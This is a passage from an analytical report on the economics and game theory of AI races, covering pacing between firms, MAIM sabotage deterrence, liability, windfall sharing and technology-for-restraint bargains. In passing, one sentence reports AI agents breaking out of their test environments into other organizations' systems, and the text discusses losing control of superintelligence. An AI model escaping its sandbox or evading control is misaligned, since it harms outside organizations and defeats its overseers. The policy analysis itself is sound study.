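| Winner's advantage (W) | Uncertainty (σ) | Mutual pause is stable above | Mutual race is stable below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

A smaller winner's advantage lowers both borders because a state gains less by racing. Greater uncertainty also lowers them. When σ is 0.2, racing against a state that pauses raises the chance of winning only to 68 percent, so racing is less tempting. In Roussel and colleagues' formulas, σ measures how much luck, rather than capability or speed, decides which state gets ASI. They describe σ as uncertainty about whether ASI is possible, but in the formulas one of the states always gets it.

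For the same reason, a pause in this model is not quite a moratorium. If both states pause, one of them still ends up with a perfectly safe ASI. An agreement that kept everyone from building ASI would have payoffs more like those in Table 6, where the fear of coming second matters less.

The 15 percent is also open to question. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys of AI researchers, including one with more than 2,700 respondents in which between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of disasters on this scale. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that such estimates are very uncertain. The surveys concern the danger from AI in general, whereas the figure in the model should measure only the extra danger of racing compared with careful development. If careful development is itself risky, that extra danger could be much less than 15 percentage points, and the case for pausing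 would be weaker.

### Keeping pace with safety

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower development so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Several competitors voiced support. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government forcing them to.

In their model, two firms can change speed at any time, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). The frontier is the capability level of the more capable firm. Safety research raises a threshold at a steady speed *g*, between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits occurs at hazard rate λ.

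A firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a lower rate, β. Each firm's profit therefore grows at α − β if both race, and at *g*(α − β) if both stay on the safety threshold, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing.

When the hazard is constant, it lowers the value of future profits exactly as slower growth would. Racing is then like having profits that grow at α − β − λ with no danger. Pacing is better for both firms if *g*(α − β) is greater than that, or

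λ > (1 − *g*)(α − β).

Suppose *g* is 0.5 and α − β is 0.04. Profits grow by 4 percent per period under joint racing and by 2 percent under pacing, so pacing is better if the hazard is above 2 percent per period. With a discount rate of 5 percent, pacing is worth 1/(0.05 − 0.02) = 33.3 times a firm's current profit. Joint racing is worth 1/(0.05 − 0.04 + λ), which is 50 times current profit at a hazard of 1 percent and 25 times at 3 percent.

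Whether the firms will choose what is better for both depends on another cutoff, (1 − *g*)α. If α is 0.10 and β is 0.06, this is 5 percent. The two cutoffs give three regions:

- Below 2 percent, both firms race. Pacing cannot last, because a firm can guarantee itself at least the value of joint racing by racing, whatever its rival does.
- Between 2 and 5 percent, pacing and racing are both equilibria.
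- Above 5 percent, pacing is an equilibrium and racing by both firms in all circumstances is not.

The middle region matters most for the view that shared danger produces restraint. At a hazard of 3 percent, both firms would gain a third in value if both switched from racing to pacing, but neither can bring this about alone. If they are level and one slows down, the other still carries the frontier past the threshold, so the slower firm faces the same hazard and falls behind. A firm with a small lead does slightly better because it can hold the frontier at the threshold until its rival catches up. But during that time it gives up 5 percent of growth per period to avoid a hazard of 3 percent. Against a rival that will never slow down, this is worth doing only when the hazard is above 5 percent.

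If the firms manage to pace, each can keep the other pacing by threatening to race permanently if the other races. Fudenberg and Koh show that when the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, this threat, known as grim trigger, sustains pacing whenever both firms prefer pacing to joint racing. Pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide new models for a while.

Faster safety research also helps. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the cutoffs fall to 1 and 2.5 percent, because firms that keep to the threshold give up less growth. So funding safety research could make firms more willing to wait for it and make their products safer.

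These results apply to firms that are equally capable and start at the threshold. Restraint is harder to achieve once firms have passed it, because AI that is already too capable for current safety methods remains hazardous during a pause. With a hazard of 3 percent and the other numbers above, two equally capable firms will wait for safety to catch up only if that takes less than about six and a half periods. If it takes longer, they keep racing even when both follow the pacing strategy, because waiting would cost them too much profit and leave them exposed to the hazard in the meantime.

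However, Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' lost profits as the cost of disaster. Executives who also cared about other people, or about their own lives, would be more willing to slow down.

### Turning the case for racing against itself

The military case for racing is that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage over every other, so no state can risk coming second. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept this for the sake of argument and ask what else would follow from it.

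If superintelligence could defeat any army, they argue, then a system that escaped control would be a mortal danger to the state that built it. Losing control would also be more likely, because a state could gain such a military advantage only if its AI improved too quickly for others to keep up, which would leave little time to find new methods of control.

Rivals that saw the project coming would have a reason to attack it. Katzke and Futerman think that a state could avoid this only if its rivals did not understand what was at stake, if it could keep the project secret, or if its rivals expected to win. But rivals that do not understand the stakes are not racing, and a project that needs so much energy and equipment is unlikely to stay secret. Rivals that expect to win must be close behind, which leaves no spare time for safety. Even if the project succeeded, the few people who controlled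 the system would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens as over rival states, so an American project to defend democracy could end democracy in the United States.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a "trust dilemma", another name for a Stag Hunt. Their payoff table describes an easier game, in which cooperation is the best choice even if the other side defects, but they do not make that stronger claim in their argument.

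Their own example shows why. Suppose the United States is about to build a superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build one, and it regards Chinese dominance as no better than losing control. Building is therefore less risky than holding back, so the United States builds. It would hold back only if its estimate of the chance that China builds one fell below 10 percent.

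A decisive advantage, if we assume one, thus raises the harm from a disaster, but also the harm from trusting a rival that cheats. Katzke and Futerman hope that verification will help, and they expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. This is doubtful if companies work toward superintelligence by improving the same general models they sell to the public.

Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, hold that mutual restraint on the most advanced AI is the rational choice for each state. In a Stag Hunt, however, whether restraint is rational depends on what each state expects the other to do. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, writes that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. She thinks shared warning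 signs and enforceable brakes could give states this confidence even if they do not trust each other.

### Leaders who doubt the danger

A danger affects leaders' choices only if they believe in it. This is a serious problem for the case for restraint, because the two governments that matter most do not seem to think disaster is close.

Chan writes in *China is scared of AI* that Chinese political leaders and the founders of Chinese AI companies do not talk about AI as an existential threat in the way some American executives do. Chinese companies have limited computing power and believe that rapid AI self-improvement is a long way off. Policymakers seem to agree, and Chan asks why they would accept a slowdown to prevent a crisis they do not expect. President Trump wanted to leave AI development largely as it was, according to *US and China are unlikely to limit the development*, an Indian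 Express opinion piece on his September 2026 summit with Xi Jinping. He had also rejected calls for international cooperation in his address to the UN General Assembly.

Roussel and colleagues reply that perceptions are changing. They cite a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which gathered more than 30,000 signatures, polls in which 61 percent of Americans said AI poses risks to humanity, and the declaration on catastrophic risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in November 2023. But opinion among researchers and the public is weak evidence of what leaders think. The government measures that Roussel and colleagues cite produced safety institutes and test reports but did not limit the pace of development.

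A better reply is that restraint can be rational even for leaders who think disaster is unlikely. By the formula for Table 6, a 1 percent chance of disaster is enough to make restraint rational for a leader who regards disaster as at least 99 times as bad as victory is good. This reply applies only to leaders who take the possibility seriously enough to weigh it.

Doubts about superintelligence should also reduce the appeal of the prize. In the earlier example with different estimates, Birch put the danger at 5 percent, for an expected loss of 1, and raced because the winner's advantage was 8. If Birch also thinks AGI would be less powerful than Ash expects, it might put the winner's advantage at 3. Racing would then gain Birch 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, less than the expected loss of 1, so it would hold back if Ash did. Restraint is hardest to reach with a leader who believes in the prize but not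 in the danger. Chan's account of China does not quite fit that description, though he reports that its companies are trying to go faster to catch up with American ones.

Governments may also share smaller fears. Chan describes Chinese leaders as worried about social unrest and, increasingly, about cyberattacks, especially after Anthropic announced a model with much stronger hacking abilities in April 2026. The Indian Express points to AI agents that have broken out of their test environments and into other organizations' systems, and argues that cooperation does not require agreement about superintelligence. But the cooperation it considers most feasible is incident reporting and crisis communication, neither of which would slow anyone down.

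These models are therefore a poor basis for predicting a slowdown while leaders see the danger as they do now. A serious accident might change that by altering the beliefs on which the payoffs in a Stag Hunt depend. But it would have to convince both governments, because one that still doubted the danger would race and lead the other to do the same.

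## Threats as a source of restraint

A leader who doubts that AI is dangerous has little reason to fear a shared catastrophe, but may still hold back if a rival threatens to punish racing. The threat can work even if the two sides disagree about the technology, as long as the leader believes the rival will carry it out. Strategists worked out how such threats operate, and what their drawbacks are, while explaining why nuclear states might not attack each other.

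### Why surviving weapons deter an attack

Suppose two nuclear states, North and South, are at peace, which each values at 0. North is considering a surprise attack. If the attack destroyed all of South's weapons, North would gain 10 by being rid of a rival. If South struck back, North would lose 200. Let *s* be the chance that South strikes back. North's expected payoff from attacking is 10(1 − *s*) − 200*s*, which is negative whenever *s* is above 10/210, or about 4.8 percent.

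South therefore needs a *secure second strike*, the ability to retaliate after an attack, for example from submarines that North cannot find. It does not need a defense against missiles or as many weapons as North. When both states have a secure second strike, neither gains by attacking. Strategists call this mutual assured destruction, or MAD. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), MAD has limited conflict between great powers since the late 1950s.

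Secure weapons also remove a reason to attack out of fear. Suppose neither state's weapons would survive a first strike. North does not want a war and would lose 10 by starting one, but it would lose 200 if South struck first. North is then better off attacking as soon as it thinks South is more than 5 percent likely to do so. South can reason the same way, so each state's fear gives the other more reason to fear. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. If both sides can retaliate, striking first would not save North from destruction, so North can wait.

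Even a 5 percent chance of retaliation is enough to deter North from destroying South, although South would gain nothing by retaliating once it had been destroyed. A threat of nuclear war over something smaller is much harder to believe. Suppose North is about to seize an island worth 10 to South, and South has threatened to respond with a war that would leave South 200 worse off. Once North has seized the island, South does better to accept the loss than to fight, and North knows this. For this reason, game theorists work backwards from the end of a game and disregard any threat that a rational player would not want to carry out.

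### The threat that leaves something to chance

Schelling's answer, in *The Strategy of Conflict*, was to threaten a risk of war instead of a war. South can move troops to the island, put its forces on alert and give local commanders more freedom to act. Each step makes an accidental war more likely, without South ever having to decide to destroy both countries. Schelling compared the brink of war to a slope that gets steeper towards the bottom, where a person may slip without choosing to jump. Using this risk to make a rival give way is called *brinkmanship*.

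South would lose 10 by yielding and 200 in a war. If it stands firm, there is a chance *r* of war, and otherwise North gives way, so South's expected loss is 200*r*. This is less than 10 if *r* is below 5 percent. South will therefore accept up to a 5 percent risk of war over the island, although it would yield if war were certain.

The risk also has to be large enough to make North give way. If the island is worth 4 to North, and North, like South, would lose 200 in a war, North does better to give way when the risk is above 2 percent. Any risk between 2 and 5 percent will then protect the island. If the island is worth 12 to North, South would have to create a risk above 6 percent, which is more than it will accept. The side that cares more about the issue, relative to its fear of war, can therefore accept a higher risk. Each side has a reason to exaggerate how much it cares, as in Chicken.

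In a real crisis, each side has to guess the other's limits. If both knew them, the weaker side would give way at once and nobody would run any risk. Suppose North would also lose 10 by yielding, and the two states raise the stakes in steps that each carry a 2 percent chance of war. Both expect the other to give way after the next step. Each step seems worthwhile because a 2 percent chance of losing 200 is an expected loss of only 4, less than the 10 lost by yielding, and the risks already run no longer affect the choice. But the chance of war over three steps is 1 − 0.98³, or 5.9 percent, which is more than either would have accepted at the start. The near misses of the Cold War suggest that leaders did run risks of this kind.

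### Sabotage in place of retaliation

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former head of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) proposed a form of deterrence for superintelligence called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) explain in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a state that built superintelligence could dominate every other state if it kept control of it, and would endanger everyone if it lost control. Its rivals therefore have a reason to disable the project before it succeeds, and a state that expects them to do so has less reason to start.

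The threat can come from states that have no hope of winning the race. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* suggests that even Vladimir Putin, who has little chance of getting the technology first, might threaten sabotage. A state could begin with covert interference in a rival's training runs, then move to open cyberattacks and finally to physical attacks on data centers. The clearest trigger would be an *intelligence recursion*, in which fully autonomous AI systems carry out AI research and design their own successors.

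Although its name recalls MAD, MAIM requires AI projects that are vulnerable to attack, whereas nuclear deterrence requires weapons that can survive one. Hendrycks and Khoja describe MAIM as pre-emption and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. They argue that it works whether or not the victim can identify the saboteur, because the prospect of losing the project is the deterrent. They hope it will hold off the most dangerous projects for some years, until states can agree on limits and verify them.

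Sabotage deters better the more often it works. Suppose a successful bid for superintelligence would be worth 100 to North, and making the bid takes resources worth 10. If South stops the bid with probability *s*, North's expected gain is 100(1 − *s*) − 10. Sabotage alone deters North only if it works more than 90 percent of the time. If it works half the time, the bid is still worth 40 to North, so South would also have to threaten a punishment with an expected loss to North of more than 40.

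Strategists distinguish between *denial*, which makes an action likely to fail, and *punishment*, which harms whoever takes the action, even if it succeeds. *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by MIRI, a research institute that favors halting the development of superintelligence, concludes that sabotage would probably only delay a determined state. Its rivals would then have to threaten to attack targets unrelated to AI or to start a wider war, which would be more dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat of sabotage can be useful even if it does not stop a project. A state that must guard against sabotage has less to spend on research and may avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack.

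### When both sides sabotage

The threat of sabotage deters a state only if the state can avoid sabotage by holding back. If South will attack North's projects whatever North does, restraint does not protect North. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a paper for the research organization RAND, examines a series of games between the United States and China. In the first, a Prisoner's Dilemma played once, mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage.

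An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a state gains 6 from its AI if nobody interferes, and 3 if its rival sabotages it. The saboteur loses 1 by carrying out the attack but takes 2 in power and influence from the victim. If both states sabotage each other, these transfers of power and influence cancel out.

**Table 8. A sabotage game**

| | China refrains | China sabotages |
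|---|---|---|
| **United States refrains** | 6, 6 | 1, 7 |
| **United States sabotages** | 7, 1 | 2, 2 |

Sabotage is the dominant strategy for both. Each ends up with 2, although each would have had 6 if both had refrained.

Root then adds "wonder weapons" that a breakthrough in AGI might produce, and finds that they strengthen the incentives to compete. Suppose such weapons raise the shift in power in Table 8 from 2 to 5. A lone saboteur then gets 10, and its victim gets −2. The gain from being the only one to sabotage and the loss from being the only one to refrain both rise from 1 to 4.

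Repeated play and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes also make Root's rivals less stable. A pre-emptive strike could leave the victim unable to punish the cheater, which would undermine the grim trigger strategy that could sustain restraint between Ash and Birch. A state that feared such a strike would also have a reason to act first.

In Root's last step, both states face growing risks from misuse, from the spread of AI to other actors, and from AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend. This can create conditions for cooperation to limit the technology's spread. Suppose the example still includes the wonder weapons, but sabotage by either state now adds an expected loss of 6 for both, perhaps because it makes their projects more secretive and rushed. A lone saboteur now gets 4, less than the 6 it would get if both refrained. But if one state sabotages, the other still does better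 to sabotage too, since it gets −4 rather than −8. The game is now a Stag Hunt and, as in Table 2, each state should refrain only if it thinks the other is at least two-thirds likely to do the same.

### Finding the project and reaching it

MAIM can restrain a race only if rivals can detect a dangerous project and sabotage it, roughly agree on which projects justify a response, and keep that response limited. Critics have challenged all four conditions.

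In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that spies who track chips and data centers may miss a new algorithm, which may matter as much and is harder to see. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that had cost much less to develop than leading American ones, and senior American officials said it surprised them. A state could also see a rival stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, and attack.

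Hendrycks and Khoja respond that poor visibility would push states towards early attacks in any race for superintelligence, and that their proposal would at least add inspections. They think the threat of sabotage could persuade rivals to accept inspections. MIRI considers this circular, because a state that needs inspections to know when to attack cannot yet make a precise threat to attack. States could avoid this problem by threatening other targets, but this would look much more like blackmail.

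Whether threats can restrain a race also depends on how fast AI advances. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, suggests that China would probably have time to notice and respond if superintelligence took months or years to emerge from current systems. A faster change could catch China unprepared, while a slower one might never give the United States a decisive advantage.

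Hendrycks and Khoja point to weaknesses in today's AI industry that rivals could exploit to attack a project. Data centers are huge and give off too much heat to hide easily underground, many companies have poor security, and the supply of advanced chips depends on a few fragile links. But a vulnerable project may still be hard to disable for long. MIRI notes that developers can restart a damaged training run from an earlier saved version. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that either the United States or China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons.

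Better defenses would also lead states to threaten more dangerous attacks. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on threats of missile strikes. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore want states to avoid hardening their projects in ways that rivals would see as a serious escalation, but a state that did this would leave its most valuable technology exposed to a rival it fears.

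### The line and the response

A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but progress in AI comes in small steps. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, compare this to slicing a salami. Suppose North can reach superintelligence in twenty steps. Each step would lower South's payoff by 5, and attacking would lower it by 20. South would rather attack than accept a total loss of 100, but no single step is worth an attack. Unless South commits to attacking at some step, North can take all twenty.

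Hendrycks and Khoja answer that an intelligence recursion is a clear enough line, and that by most projections it would take months or years to produce superintelligence. They add that even a vague line can deter. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no cyberattack has taken down the US power grid. This is weak evidence, because rivals may have had other reasons to leave the grid alone.

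The same example also counts against MAIM. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US nuclear posture review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. If this deters China from attacking the power grid, it might also deter China from attacking an American AI project. Covert sabotage would be safer for the attacker, because victims find it hard to punish attacks they cannot attribute, as Karl Mueller observes in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). But a victim might also blame the wrong state.

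MIRI suggests drawing the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers. Rivals could monitor these more easily and would have more time to respond before the situation became critical, but everyone would also have to delay some of the benefits of advanced AI.

It is hardest to keep the response limited when both sides believe time is short. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues fear a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side searches for signs that the other is close to success. Arnold describes a spiral in which a state attacks first because it expects sabotage, much like the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a ladder of responses would reduce this danger, because early, minor sabotage would warn a rival that it had crossed a line. This would work only if the rival saw the sabotage as a warning rather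 than the start of a larger attack.

### The price of restraint

Brinkmanship would be more dangerous in a race for superintelligence than in a dispute over an island, because the fear of domination that makes threats of sabotage believable also makes states willing to run very large risks. For example, a state that would lose 100 if a rival dominated it and 200 in a war would accept up to a 50 percent risk of war to prevent domination.

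How much states have to fear from falling behind in AI is disputed. James Fearon, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that even a state with AGI could not reliably destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons, because it could never test such an attack and the rival could use decoys or other ways to deliver its weapons. If Fearon is right, falling behind would be less dangerous, and starting a war to avoid it would make less sense. But Mueller warns that fear of a disarming attack could lead a state to strike first, even if such an attack were technically impossible.

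Whether deterrence is worth its risks depends on how well it works. Suppose an unrestrained race has a 15 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, and a war would be equally bad. If threats of sabotage stopped the race but carried a 5 percent chance of war, they would cut the danger by two-thirds. If they stopped the race only half the time and carried a 10 percent chance of war, the total danger would be 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.5 × 0.15, or about 17 percent, slightly more than the danger from the race alone.

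Mazarr would prefer to make AI projects harder to attack. He proposes that the United States and China promise not to strike each other's projects, and that the United States spread out and protect its data centers and prepare society for accidents and misuse. He argues that this is closer to the real logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on each side's ability to survive an attack and retaliate. But Hendrycks and Khoja think a secretive race between heavily protected projects would cause panic and escalation.

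Protection could make war less likely, but it would also make sabotage less effective at slowing AI. Frelinger and Mueller accept this in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026). Their strategy aims to help the United States avoid disaster on the way to AGI by becoming more resilient, not to slow the technology down.

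## The view that rules can change the incentives

Threats of sabotage make racing less attractive, but they can also start a war. A rule could make racing less attractive without that danger. If Ash and Birch race because of their payoffs, an authority with power over both can change those payoffs.

Suppose such an authority fines any developer that races 3, and everything else in Table 1 stays the same.

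**Table 9. The Prisoner's Dilemma with a fine of 3 for racing**

| | Birch holds back | Birch races |
|---|---|---|
| **Ash holds back** | 6, 6 | 3, 4 |
| **Ash races** | 4, 3 | 2, 2 |

Holding back is now the dominant strategy, so both developers hold back, the extra danger disappears, and nobody pays the fine. Neither developer has to trust the other, as it would in a Stag Hunt, or even believe that racing is dangerous. A developer that thought racing was perfectly safe would still expect 6 from holding back and 5 from racing if its rival held back, and 4 from holding back and 3 from racing if its rival raced. Any fine above 2 makes holding back the better choice even for that developer.

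The best argument for rules is that they can restrain people who feel neither fear nor goodwill. But the example assumes an authority that can see who is racing, collect the fine and bind both sides. Real proposals differ in which payoff they change and in how much of this power they assume.

### One limit for every company

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan models what a common rule, one limit that binds every developer, might achieve. In the model, three companies go through a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company devotes 5 percent of its computing power to safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between making its AI more capable and serving customers. A catastrophe caused by any company would wipe out what all three stand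 to gain. If no catastrophe occurs, one of them wins a commercial prize, and a year's head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5.

**Table 10. Chance of catastrophe with three companies**

| Situation | Computing power spent on capability | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% | 75% |
| One company restrains itself | 0.06%; its rivals 35% | 57% |
| Every company must spend 25% on safety | 75% | 54% |
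| Common rule that delays AI by at most a year | 7.7% | 47% |
| Common rule with no such limit | 0.06% | 6% |

When the companies race, they complete the takeoff period in 18 months. Under the common rule with no limit on delay, they take 69 months, during which safety research continues.

The difference arises because each racing company considers only its own payoff. Arriving a month sooner raises that expected payoff by 0.25 percent because early profits are worth more than late ones, and by another 2.5 percent because the company's odds of winning the prize improve. The company weighs this 2.75 percent gain against only its own share of the added danger, although its two rivals would lose as much as it would. It will therefore accept another month of delay only if the benefit to all three is more than three times 2.75 percent, or about 8.3 percent. Under a common rule, the companies move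 together, so none improves its odds by hurrying, and they weigh the danger to all three. They keep slowing down until another month would improve their joint prospects by only 0.25 percent.

Gan then separates the effect of the prize from the effect of the harm that companies ignore. If the prize no longer depended on speed, the risk would fall from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the reduction that the common rule achieves. If each company first had to count all the harm from its own research, the risk would fall to 33 percent, and removing the contest for the prize would then account for only 39 percent of the total reduction. The order matters because a company that counts only a third of the harm gives three times as much weight to every reason to hurry, including the prize. The contest's share averages 65 percent over the two orders. If racing carried a 25 percent risk instead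 of 75, that average would be 44 percent, and making companies count the harm would slow them more than removing the contest would.

One company's restraint achieves little because the other two are still dangerous. If they carried on as before, the risk would still be 61 percent. With one fewer serious competitor, they slow down somewhat, which lowers the risk to 57 percent. Even this slowdown is uncertain, because if the prize were smaller, a small step back by one company would make the others speed up. A voluntary agreement among all three would not hold in the model either, since each could gain by going faster.

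Requiring more safety research has a different weakness. When every company must use 25 percent of its computing power for safety, AI becomes less dangerous at any given speed, so slowing down prevents less harm. The companies respond by raising the share they use for capability from 50 to 75 percent, and the risk falls only to 53.6 percent. With a common rule on speed as well, the same safety requirement would reduce the risk to 4.1 percent. Such a large response is hard to believe, however, because it leaves the companies no computing power to serve customers. The model allows it only because it does not count income from customers.

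Full publication would slow the companies as much as a common rule would. If each company published its findings about capability immediately, all three would work from the same knowledge and none could get ahead. Each company's research would also move the whole industry towards both the payoff and the danger, so no company would have a reason to discount the danger. Gan treats this as an ideal case. Real companies publish late and keep some research to themselves, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

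On September 29, 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised internal controls on their models, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord has no penalties and sets no limit on speed, so in the model it does not slow the race, because each company gains as much as before by going faster. Audits could still reduce the risk by leading companies to do more safety research, or to do it better. But if safety research became more productive, the companies would race harder, which would cancel between 26 and 34 percent of the improvement. Turning the accord into law would make the controls binding but still leave each company free to choose its speed.

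All these percentages are illustrative. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and reflect its judgment. Gan also assumes that racing companies spend half their computing power on capability and sets the importance of a head start to produce that result, so the model cannot show that companies race this hard. If a head start mattered half as much, the risk from racing would be 49 percent. The comparison between rules is more useful than any single figure. A limit on speed reduces risk much more than a safety requirement that leaves speed alone, as long as delay gives researchers time to make AI safer.

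### Making developers pay for the danger

A government that cannot measure speed could instead make a developer liable for the harm its technology causes. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by the finance scholar David Tan, gives a formula for how large the liability would have to be.

Suppose two rivals can each deploy AGI at a cost of 10, and the first to deploy takes the whole prize. Deployment carries a 20 percent chance of a disaster in which each rival would lose 100. Both would suffer that loss whoever deployed, so it doesn't affect either one's decision. A developer therefore deploys as soon as 80 percent of the AI's value exceeds the cost of 10, which means a value above 12.5. But together the rivals would lose 200 in a disaster, an expected loss of 40. Deployment is worthwhile for the pair only if 80 percent of the value exceeds that expected loss plus the cost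 of 10, which means a value above 62.5.

An extra charge of 200 on a developer whose AI causes the disaster would close this gap, since it adds 40 to the expected cost of deploying. Tan calls this the double liability rule, because the charge is twice what each rival would lose. A smaller charge of 50 would also help, by making the developer wait until the AI was worth 25. The double liability rule covers only the two rivals' losses, so protecting everyone else would take a larger charge.

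After a large enough catastrophe, there may be nobody left to pay or to sue. Tan therefore proposes that developers hand over money before they deploy, through an escrow account or a catastrophe bond. A developer would lose its deposit if it deployed without an independent safety certificate, even if no harm followed.

In the formula, the developer pays only if its AI fails, which happens one time in five, so a charge of 200 has an expected value of 40. A deposit of 40 would have the same effect if the developer were certain to lose it by deploying without a certificate. This would work only if the certificates were reliable, and a developer with a certificate could still cause a disaster.

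Tan accepts that no company or government could deposit twice the cost of global ruin, and thinks liability works best for severe accidents that society would survive. A developer that expected to dominate its rivals might also decide that winning was worth losing the deposit.

### Sharing the prize

Another way to slow a race is to narrow the gap between the winner's payoff and the loser's. In Table 1, that gap is 8. If the winner had to give the loser 3, the gap would fall to 2. A developer whose rival held back would then get 5.5 by racing and 6 by holding back, so the game would become a Stag Hunt.

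*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2019) proposed that AI companies promise in advance to donate a large part of any profits so great that only a fundamental breakthrough in AI could produce them. The donations were meant to benefit humanity broadly. Tan adapts the idea so that a share goes to the loser of the race.

In the example with a 20 percent chance of disaster, giving the loser 40 percent of the AI's value would make both rivals wait until the AI was worth 62.5, as would the liability of 200. If a disaster cost each rival 1,000 instead of 100, the loser's share would have to rise to about 49 percent. The necessary share never exceeds half, because with an equal split neither rival does better by going first. The necessary liability grows as fast as the losses from a disaster. Sharing the prize is therefore more practical against the largest dangers, if the winner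 keeps its promise to share.

That condition is hard to meet. A company has a reason to sign while it is unsure of winning, but it may want to leave once it is ahead. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds such a promise to a model of an AI race and finds that companies gain by joining in a wide range of cases. They join more often when the race is more dangerous, and in the model they rarely want to withdraw, even after learning how capable their rivals are. But the companies must also find the promise credible. A court might enforce it against an ordinary company, but a winner with the overwhelming power that Tan assumes could refuse to pay.

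### Trading technology for restraint

This problem is hardest to solve between states, since no court can make a powerful state pay. In a preliminary paper, *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) look for a bargain that each side would keep out of self-interest. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear power and checks that they are not building weapons.

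In their model, one state leads another in AI. Research by either can produce useful discoveries but can also cause failures that harm both. After some unknown number of discoveries, a state reaches transformative AI, which brings it a lasting benefit and does its rival lasting harm. Under the bargain, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader makes a new discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap stays the same. If either side breaks the agreement, the race resumes for good.

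The leader gains because it is certain to arrive first. The laggard gets technology without paying for research, and the leader has already found the faults in it. Both also benefit because only one state runs risky experiments.

To get the laggard to stop racing, the leader would often do better to share technology than to pay money, because shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to punish a leader that cheats. If the leader paid money, the gap would grow with every discovery until the laggard was no longer a threat and the leader could stop paying. The laggard would foresee this and start racing again while it still had a chance. The leader would expect that and stop paying even earlier, so in some cases the agreement would never begin.

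The size of the gap can decide whether a bargain is possible. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, both states accept when the leader is two discoveries ahead. At a gap of one, the laggard refuses because it would rather try to win, and at three or more, the leader refuses because it has too little to fear. When Stafford and Trager reduce the cost of losing the race, the bargain fails at every gap because the leader no longer has a reason to share. High stakes, which usually make races more dangerous, can therefore make a bargain possible. They also find that the bargain can sometimes survive when one side cannot observe whether the other is complying.

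Their historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union first agreed on a simple ban on spreading nuclear weapons. Countries without such weapons objected to a permanent division between nuclear and non-nuclear states, and several of them could have built a bomb within about ten years. In 1968, the UN General Assembly approved a treaty that also promised them civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries can build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them.

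The treaty is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that sharing technology caused the restraint. Stafford and Trager note that security guarantees also mattered, and that some studies find that countries receiving civilian nuclear help are more likely to seek weapons. The comparison with AI is also imperfect. The nuclear powers already had the bomb, whereas a state that accepted this bargain over AI would be conceding a race that was still undecided. It would have to trust the leader not to use transformative AI to dominate it.

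### Cheaper computing for careful developers

Governments can also influence developers by changing the price of computing power. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) model competitors that divide their spending between safety and performance. Spending on safety leaves less for performance, which one of the researchers calls the safety tax in a summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*.

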